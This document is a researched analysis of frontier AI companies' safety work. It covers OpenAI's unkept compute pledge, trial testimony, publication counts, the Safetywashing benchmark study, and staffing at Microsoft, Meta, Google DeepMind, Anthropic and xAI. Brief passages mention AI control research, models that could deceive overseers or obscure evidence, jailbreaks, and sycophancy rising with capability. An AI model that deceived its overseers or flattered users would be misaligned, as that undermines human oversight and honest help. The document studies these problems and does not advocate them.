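The two reports also use different denominators. Kahn's sources all said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, the total named in the pledge. The four later sources gave a share of "the company's compute", which could mean all of it or only R&D compute. If the total had doubled since July 2023, the New Yorker's range would equal 2–4% of the July 2023 total.

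OpenAI could have settled these questions by publishing the team's usage for those ten months, but it has not done so. This proves little by itself, since companies rarely publish internal budgets. But OpenAI had made a public promise stated as a percentage, and only it could show whether it had kept that promise.

OpenAI's exit terms also affect the evidence. Departing employees had to sign a separation agreement that barred them from disparaging the company. If they criticised it in public or acknowledged that the clause existed, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Anyone who refused to sign also lost the equity. After the news site Vox reported these terms, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork.

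Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity or their jobs. Under those terms, the silence of other former employees in May 2024 is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI kept its word. But anonymity also makes the sources' claims harder to assess. People who feel that their employer cheated them are more likely to call a reporter than people who don't, and nobody outside can check how much of the company's budget each source could see. Two years after Altman promised to fix the agreements, the four people who gave the New Yorker its figure still did so anonymously.

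Still, the accounts are reasonably credible. The sources disagreed about timing, which suggests that they hadn't agreed on a story, and Leike's signed statement matches their accounts where they overlap. The team very likely got far less than a fifth of the July 2023 compute, but the range of one to two per cent is less certain.

### What the Musk trial added

Several of the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who left its board in 2018, brought against the company, Altman and Brockman. Musk accused them of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Thousands of pages of evidence became public before the trial, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and Murati, according to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*.

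Sutskever testified on 11 May that the team's purpose had been to find technical means of keeping "unbelievably powerful AI" controlled and safe, and that it was doing "the most important work for the long term". Piedmont Exedra's account of his testimony contains no figure for the team's compute.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, another OpenAI safety team, gave more relevant testimony. She said that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The exchange did not concern the 20% pledge. Campbell also recalled hearing at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would be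 disbanded. Press reports from the time, which are more reliable on the date, put the closure in May 2024.

Murati could have said the most about the pledge, since Farrow and Marantz report that she called it unrealistic and Kahn's sources say she was involved in decisions on flex requests. In the part of her video deposition that Dupré describes, however, lawyers asked her about a safety review. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony concerns checks before a release, so it supports Leike's complaint about safety processes but not his complaint about compute.

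Sutskever's deposition is a reason to be cautious about Murati's evidence on Altman, and about insiders' accounts in general. He said that she was the source of his memo's charge about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, that he had believed it without checking, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Her testimony about what Altman told her was at least firsthand, but the remark about the pledge attributed to her reached the public through two reporters, whose source for it may or may not have been Leike.

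Three weeks of testimony added so little partly because Musk's case was about the company's structure and who profited from it, and partly because the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, as ABC News reported. The testimony came closest to the subject when a lawyer for OpenAI asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI couldn't pursue for lack of money. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. He could have mentioned that the superalignment team had asked for chips and been refused, although that was in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI had much less money.

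KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk was not suing over the pledge, so the verdict doesn't bear on it. In press accounts of the testimony, no witness gave a figure for the team's compute.

### Which promise OpenAI broke

The announcement allowed several readings of the 20%, and the evidence treats them very differently.

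| What OpenAI promised | After ten months | When the team closed |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute, in use throughout | Broken, probably from the start | Already broken |
| 5% of the July 2023 compute in each of four years | Probably well behind | Broken, if the promise was to the team |
| 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth | Roughly on schedule | Broken, if the promise was to the team |
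| A fifth of each year's own compute | Short by a factor of 10 to 20 | Already broken |

If OpenAI owed the team a fifth of its July 2023 chips for the whole period, as in the first row, Kahn's sources are enough to show that it broke its pledge, because they said the team never got close to that share. OpenAI might have asked for a few months to hand over the chips, but the sources said the allocation got worse with time. The New Yorker's figure is enough to settle the last row, but OpenAI never made the promise described there.

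Checking the second row requires converting the New Yorker's range into a share of the July 2023 amount, because Kahn's sources ruled out anything near 20% but not 5%. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily at a rate that triples it in a year, roughly what the company's own power figures show, its average over the first ten months was about 1.6 times the starting level. The New Yorker's 1–2% would then equal 1.6–3.3% of the starting level, and less of the secured total, which also included chips still on order. The team would have been getting at most two thirds of an even 5%. To make up the year's shortfall by July, OpenAI would have had to give it between 14% and 22% of the July 2023 compute for the last two months, about as much as the most generous reading of the pledge required throughout.

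The company's best defence is the schedule in the third row, with small amounts of compute for three years and a great deal in the fourth. That schedule would have produced the situation the sources describe in May 2024. Leike had said in 2023 that nothing his team had was ready to run at scale. But he later complained of struggling for compute, so by then the team apparently had experiments that needed more than it was getting.

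Murati's reported remark also counts against this reading. If the company's compute kept tripling each year, a late burst would have taken well under 1% of it by the fourth year, and she would have had little reason to call that unrealistic. Her remark makes more sense if she thought OpenAI had promised to provide a fifth of its chips right away, which it had plainly failed to do.

On the two middle readings, whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on who was supposed to receive the compute. If it was the Superalignment team, OpenAI broke the promise in May 2024, because it closed the team before the four years were up. But Leike had said that the compute was for the alignment problem and not necessarily for his team. On that view, OpenAI could close the team, give its work to others and still have until July 2027 to use the rest of the promised fifth of its compute. The figures from both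 sets of sources cover only the Superalignment team, so alignment work elsewhere in the company would raise the total by an unknown amount.

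## What counts of the companies' published papers show

Most of the evidence on how much compute OpenAI gave its alignment team comes from anonymous sources. Published papers are easier to check, though each company decides which ones to release.

### Eighty papers on severe risks

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a large archive of preprints for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They put each paper in the category that fit it best. In September 2024, they corrected a coding error that had left some relevant papers out of the first version.

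| Approach | Papers | What the research tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Improve the use of people's judgements in training |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep a model from failing on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test for dangerous capabilities or intentions |
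| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Find out whether models try to gain resources or control, and stop them |
| Honest AI | 3 | Make models report what they actually "believe" |
| Safety by design | 2 | Replace today's training methods with ones that allow stronger guarantees |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Build a small misaligned model on purpose and study it |
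| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned |

Delaney and colleagues counted only research that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They left out work on fixing systems already in use, which excludes much of product safety. Their figures therefore show what the companies' published research on severe risks consists of, but not how the companies divide their effort between product safety and long-term alignment research.

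Even within that sample, the amount of long-term alignment research depends on whether RLHF is included. Interpretability, power-seeking, honesty, safety by design and model organisms add up to 28 papers, or 35%. Adding the human-feedback papers brings the total to 59, or 74%. That category ranges from methods already in commercial use to ideas such as debate, in which two copies of an AI system criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. It also includes the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong experiments.

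Some of the low numbers come from the search method. Google DeepMind has a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems, and it has published a set of cooperation tests called Melting Pot. The count left out those papers for reasons such as a first author who worked elsewhere or a title that lacked the right words. The zero for control is easier to justify, because Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that was presented as control research, and its lead author worked at none of the three companies.

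### What a company gains from each approach

Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from each kind of research. They looked at reputation, regulation and whether the work also improves the company's products.

Within human feedback research, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods like RLHF, which already works and makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to produce insults or text that a regulator might ban. Debate, another method in the category, would need years more research.

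Robustness has a similar appeal. A more robust system would have spared Microsoft the embarrassment of Bing Chat's alter ego, Sydney, threatening users. Evaluations give a company something to show regulators, but Delaney and colleagues worried that companies designing their own tests might choose ones that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Paying an outside firm would only partly fix this, because the firm might get more business by offering easier tests.

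Interpretability research is harder to explain by commercial incentives, because few customers would notice it. Delaney and colleagues suggested that it impresses the technical people whom companies want to hire, that it might help with laws requiring AI decisions to be explainable, and that developers may find it easier to improve a model they understand. They also offered a simpler explanation, that Anthropic likes interpretability. Anthropic produced 12 of the 19 interpretability papers in their table, though their text gives the total as 17. If one company's founding interests account for most of a category, that category is weak evidence about commercial incentives in general.

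The neglected approaches mostly offer a company little, and some could hurt it:

- A company that builds a deceptive model in order to study it may frighten the public. It also creates evidence that it knew its products could be unsafe, which might make a court more likely to find it negligent after an accident.
- Work against power-seeking could make a product worse. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to plan ahead and pursue its objectives persistently, and those are the tendencies that this research tries to restrain.
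- When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no single company has much reason to pay for preventing it.
- Safety by design could mean giving up deep learning, the technique on which these companies have built their products.

Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

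This analysis is sensible, but once a company has published a lot of research on a topic, it is easy to find an incentive for it. Delaney and colleagues also left out the values of founders and staff, because they found it unclear how these affect research priorities and thought rising profits might weaken them. This omission matters for explaining OpenAI's 2023 pledge. None of their three incentives obviously predicts such a large promise for research with no customer, unless reputation includes keeping worried researchers from leaving.

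### Research on products already in use

A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), also covers the product side. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

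Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It had nothing by Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and part of Delaney and colleagues' collection, which means the two studies are not fully independent. A keyword search for terms such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness" removed about half of the papers, and an OpenAI language model rejected about two thirds of the rest. A language model then assigned each remaining paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

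On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing and on alignment before release, and their output in both areas grew quickly. They published little on AI agents or on the effects of products in use, and universities published most of the work on ethics and bias.

A separate keyword search looked for sensitive uses and known problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. About 4% of the companies' papers touched on any of these, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but the gap was much wider on misinformation (53 papers to 8) and medicine (53 to 9). The companies came closest to matching the universities on accuracy, with 24 papers to the universities'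 28. Accuracy covers hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and coding errors. It also has the clearest commercial payoff of these problems, because paying customers notice wrong answers and broken code, and fixing them improves the product.

Strauss and colleagues found just four papers about moderating or filtering content in more than five years of publications. Going by their titles, two are about screening advertisements on Google, one is about discussions in open-source software projects, and one is about helping moderators recognise implied bias.

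Taken at face value, this study is evidence against the claim that visible safety work crowds out alignment research, because published alignment research grew while published research on harms to users stayed marginal. Strauss and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that companies neglect present harms, partly because of a philosophy that treats unlikely catastrophes as the main danger and partly for commercial reasons.

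But it is weak evidence against the claim. The alignment category includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" for users, so it would cover both a paper on teaching a chatbot to follow instructions and one on deceptive superhuman systems. Growth in that category could come entirely from product work. The corporate total is also mostly Google's, which makes it a poor guide to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose priorities are most in dispute. After the adjustment for authorship, Google and DeepMind together account for 969 of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers, while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62.

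The lack of papers on moderation doesn't prove that nobody was doing the work either. OpenAI has run a filter on ChatGPT since its launch. Strauss and colleagues explain that a company might study its deployed products without publishing the results, because its logs could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and publishing them would invite lawsuits. Their sample also excludes system cards, the documents that companies issue with new models, which contain much of what the public learns about safety testing.

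The data also omit the InstructGPT paper, whose roughly 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. In different places, Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models as having helped with the sorting, which would make the result hard to reproduce.

### Newer lists and grades

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of an annual survey, appears to have the most recent list by company. It covers the year to November 2025 and lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta.

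For the first three companies that makes 48 in a year, or four a month, compared with about 2.6 a month in the count by Delaney and colleagues. The difference doesn't show growth, because the reviewers included blog posts, labelled each list "some outputs", and spent only about two hours on each entry. OpenAI's 13 in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* include an update to its Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy. The reviewers also left out work on misuse and most work close to products, so their list has the same gap as the 2024 study. A commenter whose group's work appears in the review said that three of the group's listed titles were invented, though the links were correct, and that a critique listed beside them didn't seem to exist. The commenter couldn't tell how many other sections had the same problem.

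By 2025, the field as a whole had produced much more research on some of the approaches where Delaney and colleagues had found almost no papers. The reviewers listed 22 outputs on control and 17 on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. But these lists include work from universities and non-profits as well as companies, so they can't confirm the forecast about what companies would do.

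A much larger count, *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten leading venues between 2020 and 2025 and measures the share on safety and on ethics by venue and year. These figures don't separate company papers from university papers, but they show how fast the total is growing. NeurIPS, the largest of the machine-learning conferences in the sample, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. If a company had the same number of safety papers accepted there in both years, their share of the conference would have fallen by 64%.

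The newest comparison of companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), gives grades instead of counts. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Technical safety research is one of four indicators under "existential safety", along with a company's strategy, its internal monitoring and its support for outside research. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in that category, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Under "current harms", those three got B−, C and C, and none of the nine scored lower than it did on existential safety.

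The companies' grades are better for present harms than for future ones, the reverse of the pattern in the study by Strauss and colleagues. But the grades don't measure effort. The panel graded against absolute standards, and nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, so a company could spend heavily on the problem and still deserve a D. "Current harms" also includes military use and watermarking, which are only loosely related to stopping a chatbot from hurting its users.

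### What the papers leave out

The number of papers on a topic can be a poor guide to spending, as the 2025 review shows. The reviewers estimated that more than 500 full-time staff, "in some sense", work on what they call iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model according to its outputs, as RLHF does. They listed 18 outputs under that heading and 44 under sparse coding, an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts. Estimating staff from these counts would suggest that sparse coding employed more than twice as many people as iterative alignment, which is very unlikely. Leike's rough numbers for OpenAI in 2023 also had far more people on RLHF than on future systems.

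Part of the reason is that some kinds of safety work need far more staff and computing than others. Researchers can improve interpretability methods without using the largest models, as Delaney and colleagues pointed out, so a small team can produce many papers with few chips. Running an abuse-monitoring service for hundreds of millions of users takes many staff and a lot of computing, and may never produce a paper.

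Publication counts are also skewed because companies keep some kinds of safety research private more than others. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private, since it could help attackers, as a description of an abuse filter could. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish and helps with hiring. If a company spent the same amount on both, its publications would make it look much more interested in interpretability.

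This bias usually favours long-term alignment research in paper counts. But Delaney and colleagues thought research on honest AI might also go unpublished, because it would make a company's products much more useful.

Companies have also become more secretive in general. Strauss and colleagues found some sign that the institutions in their sample published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back research to protect its competitive position, and they suspect that its new role in building the Gemini products also contributed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, found that the most capable systems are now the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. It also found that developers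 rarely report their frontier models' results on responsible AI benchmarks. A drop in a company's safety papers after 2023 could therefore mean less safety work or just less publishing, and the papers alone don't show which.

### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A paper can also be labelled safety research without making anything safer than it would otherwise have been. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to show progress. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's capability. If so, a company could train a bigger model, get a higher safety score and announce progress on safety.

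They first needed a single number for capability. They took 26 chat models and their scores on a dozen ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. With the rescaled scores in a matrix *B*, one row per model, and the weights in a vector PC₁, the capability score of model *i* is

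$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot \text{PC}_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With *n* models and no ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

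$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9. A correlation of zero means that a model's capability doesn't help predict its rank on the safety test. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the test.

TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, has 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. Models' scores on it had an 81.2% correlation with capability, almost the same as the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The scores correlated even more closely with the amount of compute used to train the model. A developer could therefore expect a better score by training with more compute, without doing any work on truthfulness.

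About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability in this way. They included MT-Bench (78.7%), which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, and GPQA (77.7%), a set of very hard science questions that researchers use to study scalable oversight. Most of the tests closest to users' everyday experience did not show this pattern. Scores on three kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, had correlations with capability between −28% and −43%. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −67%.

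By this measure, progress in product safety is easier to distinguish from general capability gains than progress in some alignment research, which makes counts of alignment papers a less reliable guide to safety work. The 31 papers on human feedback, the largest group in the 2024 study, belong to the area where standard benchmarks track capability most closely. Ren and colleagues could not test interpretability because it had no established benchmarks.

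The result is limited because Ren and colleagues compared different models with each other. When a researcher applies a new method to one model and raises its truthfulness score, a bigger training run doesn't explain the gain. They accept this but reply that researchers often stop controlling for this once a benchmark becomes popular. Many of their models were also small by current standards, including versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, and the correlations may have changed since 2024.

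"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" names public relations as one cause of safetywashing, especially when a company is under pressure from the public or regulators. Another is that people tend to assume whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. Both could distort paper counts, because Delaney and colleagues and Strauss and colleagues sorted papers mostly by title and abstract, where authors decide whether to call their own work safety.

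## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI staffed safety work

Companies rarely publish their safety headcounts, and paper counts are a poor guide to staffing. Most of the dated figures for these five companies come from journalists' sources, and one comes from a researcher's reply to a comment on a blog post. Ranking the companies by headcount would also mean little because their teams did very different jobs. For example, Microsoft's team was concerned about artists' livelihoods, while Google DeepMind's was concerned about superhuman machines.

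### Microsoft's ethics and society team

According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022. On 6 March 2023 the company told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team, during layoffs of 10,000 employees.

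The team belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation, and John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, delivered the news both times. In October he told staff that much of the team would move elsewhere because the chief technology officer and the chief executive were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, according to a recording of the meeting obtained by Platformer. He also promised that the team wasn't going away and that more of its work would happen inside the product teams, but the team lasted about five more months.

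When Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

The team worked on product safety in a broad sense. It designed a role-playing game to help designers imagine how a product might do harm, and later looked for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text. A prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace to sell artists' work to people who searched for their names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its test countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch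 to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since the memo also listed other measures.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI. The company said that over six years it had increased the number of people in that office and in product teams who were accountable for applying its principles, but it did not say by how many. A former employee said colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the ethics and society team's job had been to show them.

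### Meta's responsible AI team and its successors

On 18 November 2023, Meta said it was dispersing its Responsible AI team (Kaur, 2023, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*, Reuters). Most members would go to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said that Meta wanted them closer to the development of its core products, and that they would keep working to prevent harms from AI. The report gives no headcount. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* adds that Meta had laid off some of the team earlier that year.

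Meta's reason is reasonable. A safety engineer who sits with the product team can fix a problem before launch, whereas a central team may only hear about it afterwards. But that engineer also has a manager with a launch date to meet. Meta had started rolling out generative AI tools to all its advertisers the month before.

These two cases suggest that companies tend to keep safety work that makes a product easier to sell, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, and are less patient with work that asks them to slow down or remove a feature. The cases count against the broader claim that companies protect the safety work users can see and cut the rest, because both teams worked on harms from present products and disappeared just as those products were taking off. Blocking artists' names would have made Bing Image Creator less fun for its users in order to protect people who weren't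 using it. Microsoft's team also warned of complaints from artists and damage to the company's brand, but by its members' account these commercial arguments weren't enough.

The work may also have continued, with only the organisation chart changing. Both companies described the moves that way, and most of Microsoft's ethics and society staff transferred to other jobs there in 2022. Checking this would require knowing what the transferred staff worked on a year later, which neither company's statement covers.

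Neither team did long-term alignment research, so the cuts can't show whether a company under pressure would drop alignment or product safety first. Former Microsoft staff said that the company's leaders lost interest in the team's long-term thinking, but they meant thinking about how products affect society, not about how to control superhuman systems.

In August 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work again, splitting it into four teams focused on research, product and infrastructure, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. Alexandr Wang took charge of the team that builds the large language models, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, of products and applied research. FAIR, Meta's older research lab, kept the longer-term projects.

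By June 2026 Meta was hiring safety staff from Virtue AI, a start-up that sells security tools for companies' AI systems. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that three of its founders were joining with some of their staff. Bo Li and Dawn Song report to Friedman, and Sanmi Koyejo reports to the head of FAIR. The internal memo announcing the hires called keeping Meta's products and agents safe "foundational". Virtue's work is mostly product safety, and its tools include automated attacks that find weaknesses in a customer's own system and guardrails that operate while the system runs.

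In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, published in July 2026, Meta named a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment" team and an AI Security team. The first team's name suggests that alignment shares a team with the testing of models before release. Meta gave no staff numbers. The institute's panel moved Meta from sixth place to fourth, and credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe.

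### Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an August 2024 post by team members, reported that their teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, those rates amount to growth of about 90% in roughly twenty months. When a reader asked for the headcount, the reply was that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Even the low estimate is larger than the team of about 25 that OpenAI had dissolved three months earlier.

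The growth rates are of limited use because, according to the reply itself, they rest on one arbitrary way of drawing the boundaries. They also come without a total for Google DeepMind's staff, so they don't show whether the team's share of it rose or fell.

The count leaves out people who work on the safety of current products, so in 2024 Google DeepMind separated product safety from long-term alignment research more clearly than OpenAI did when Altman restated its pledge that summer. A 2025 post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, describes the team as the company's main group for technical approaches to severe harms, with two areas of work. AGI Alignment covers amplified oversight (also called scalable oversight) and interpretability. Frontier Safety develops and applies the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities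 and deciding how to respond to them.

Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr then led the team, and Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind, was its executive sponsor. Having a sponsor that senior may matter a good deal, since OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have fared worse in arguments over compute once it lost Sutskever.

The separation from product work has become less clear since then. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team as still the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on existential risk, but now concentrating more on "landing things in production". Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* page, which outside reviewers compiled, lists a mitigations subteam alongside those for interpretability and amplified oversight. The mitigations work includes banning accounts, training models to refuse requests and resisting jailbreaks.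 Those are product safety methods, even if the team uses them only against severe harms. A headcount taken today would therefore probably mix the two kinds of work more than the 2024 figure did.

Product safety and alignment research also overlap in management. Google DeepMind advertised for a lead technical programme manager for AI safety who would both coordinate the safety of the Gemini models and manage a portfolio of AGI safety and alignment research. The post is in the department for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

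Shah has given a research reason for staying close to current systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, reproduced in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he said the team usually plans three months to five years ahead, and isn't trying to foresee every problem or to know in advance how to align a superintelligence. The Superalignment team had aimed to solve that problem within four years. Shah's approach lets researchers test their ideas on existing models. It also suits a company that wants its safety staff to be useful to Gemini, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how much each consideration contributed.

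By July 2026, Shah was in charge of the team, which was hiring for multiple roles (Farquhar and Shah, 2026, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*). But Google DeepMind appears to have left blank the survey question on the size and purpose of its safety teams, so the survey doesn't update the 2024 figure.

### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company justifies building frontier models partly by arguing that some safety problems show up only in the most capable systems, so safety researchers need to study them. If this is right, the division between commercial work and alignment research is partly artificial, because product sales pay for the models researchers need.

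The evidence that safety research needs the largest models is mixed. Researchers who work only with small models might miss a problem like sycophancy, which gets worse as models become more capable. But interpretability, Anthropic's speciality, depends much less on having the largest models.

The argument also depends on outsiders being unable to study frontier models properly, which is partly up to the companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gives outside safety researchers free use of its standard models, usually up to $1,000 worth, and reserves deeper access for a very limited number of partners who test models before release. Wider access would let more of the research happen outside the companies, but that research would still depend on somebody building the models.

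In the survey, Anthropic said it had multiple safety teams, in keeping with its "origin as a safety research lab". They included alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and safeguards. The first two mostly do long-term alignment research. Safeguards is harder to classify. In its answer to the previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic divided it into a research team and the work on safeguards for Claude, its chatbot. Safeguards work includes constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to catch attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Users who run into these filters would call them product safety, but the institute cites them among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety.

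The panel criticized this balance at Anthropic, advising the company to take prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection because "detection is not prevention". The distinction is fair, because finding a deceptive pattern inside a model doesn't stop the model from acting on it. But interpretability could help prevention later by showing developers what to remove. Because Anthropic gave no headcounts, the panel couldn't compare the number of people working on interpretability with the number working on safeguards.

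A headcount would miss some safety work. Anthropic pays outside fellows to do safety research for four months at a time, mentored by its staff, and they may not appear in a count of employees. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing severe risks, Anthropic also says it expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. It acknowledges there that a capable model could deceive its overseers or obscure the evidence, so using models instead of staff for this work would add a risk that hiring more people would not.

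### xAI

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and SpaceX has since bought, had by far the smallest safety team of known size. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported for the Washington Post in February 2026 that its AI safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Their figure comes from two people, and xAI did not respond to their questions. They put similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals at dozens. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the company's chatbot Grok, which would have been a lot for three people even without any long-term research.

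At xAI, a few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December 2025. That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

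Grok's average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, despite its visible safety failures. Publicity may explain much of that increase, and downloads don't show how many new users stayed. The pressure to change came mainly from outside the market, through investigations by California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission. xAI then began recruiting for its safety team. One of the new jobs involved building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety, so the rebuilding began with product safety.

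Jimmy Ba, an xAI cofounder who had led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). By then xAI had lost two cofounders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. Musk said the company had parted with some people in a restructuring to improve its speed. Former employees told The Verge that colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and Futurism's *Safety Last*, where a former employee calls safety a "dead org", both draw on The Verge's interviews and add no independent witnesses. Some of the former employees also complained that xAI was stuck catching up with its rivals, a reason to leave that is unrelated to safety.

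Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since made a more specific allegation in a lawsuit. He says the company fired him in September 2025 after he had repeatedly complained that it wasn't making safety a priority, and before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026).

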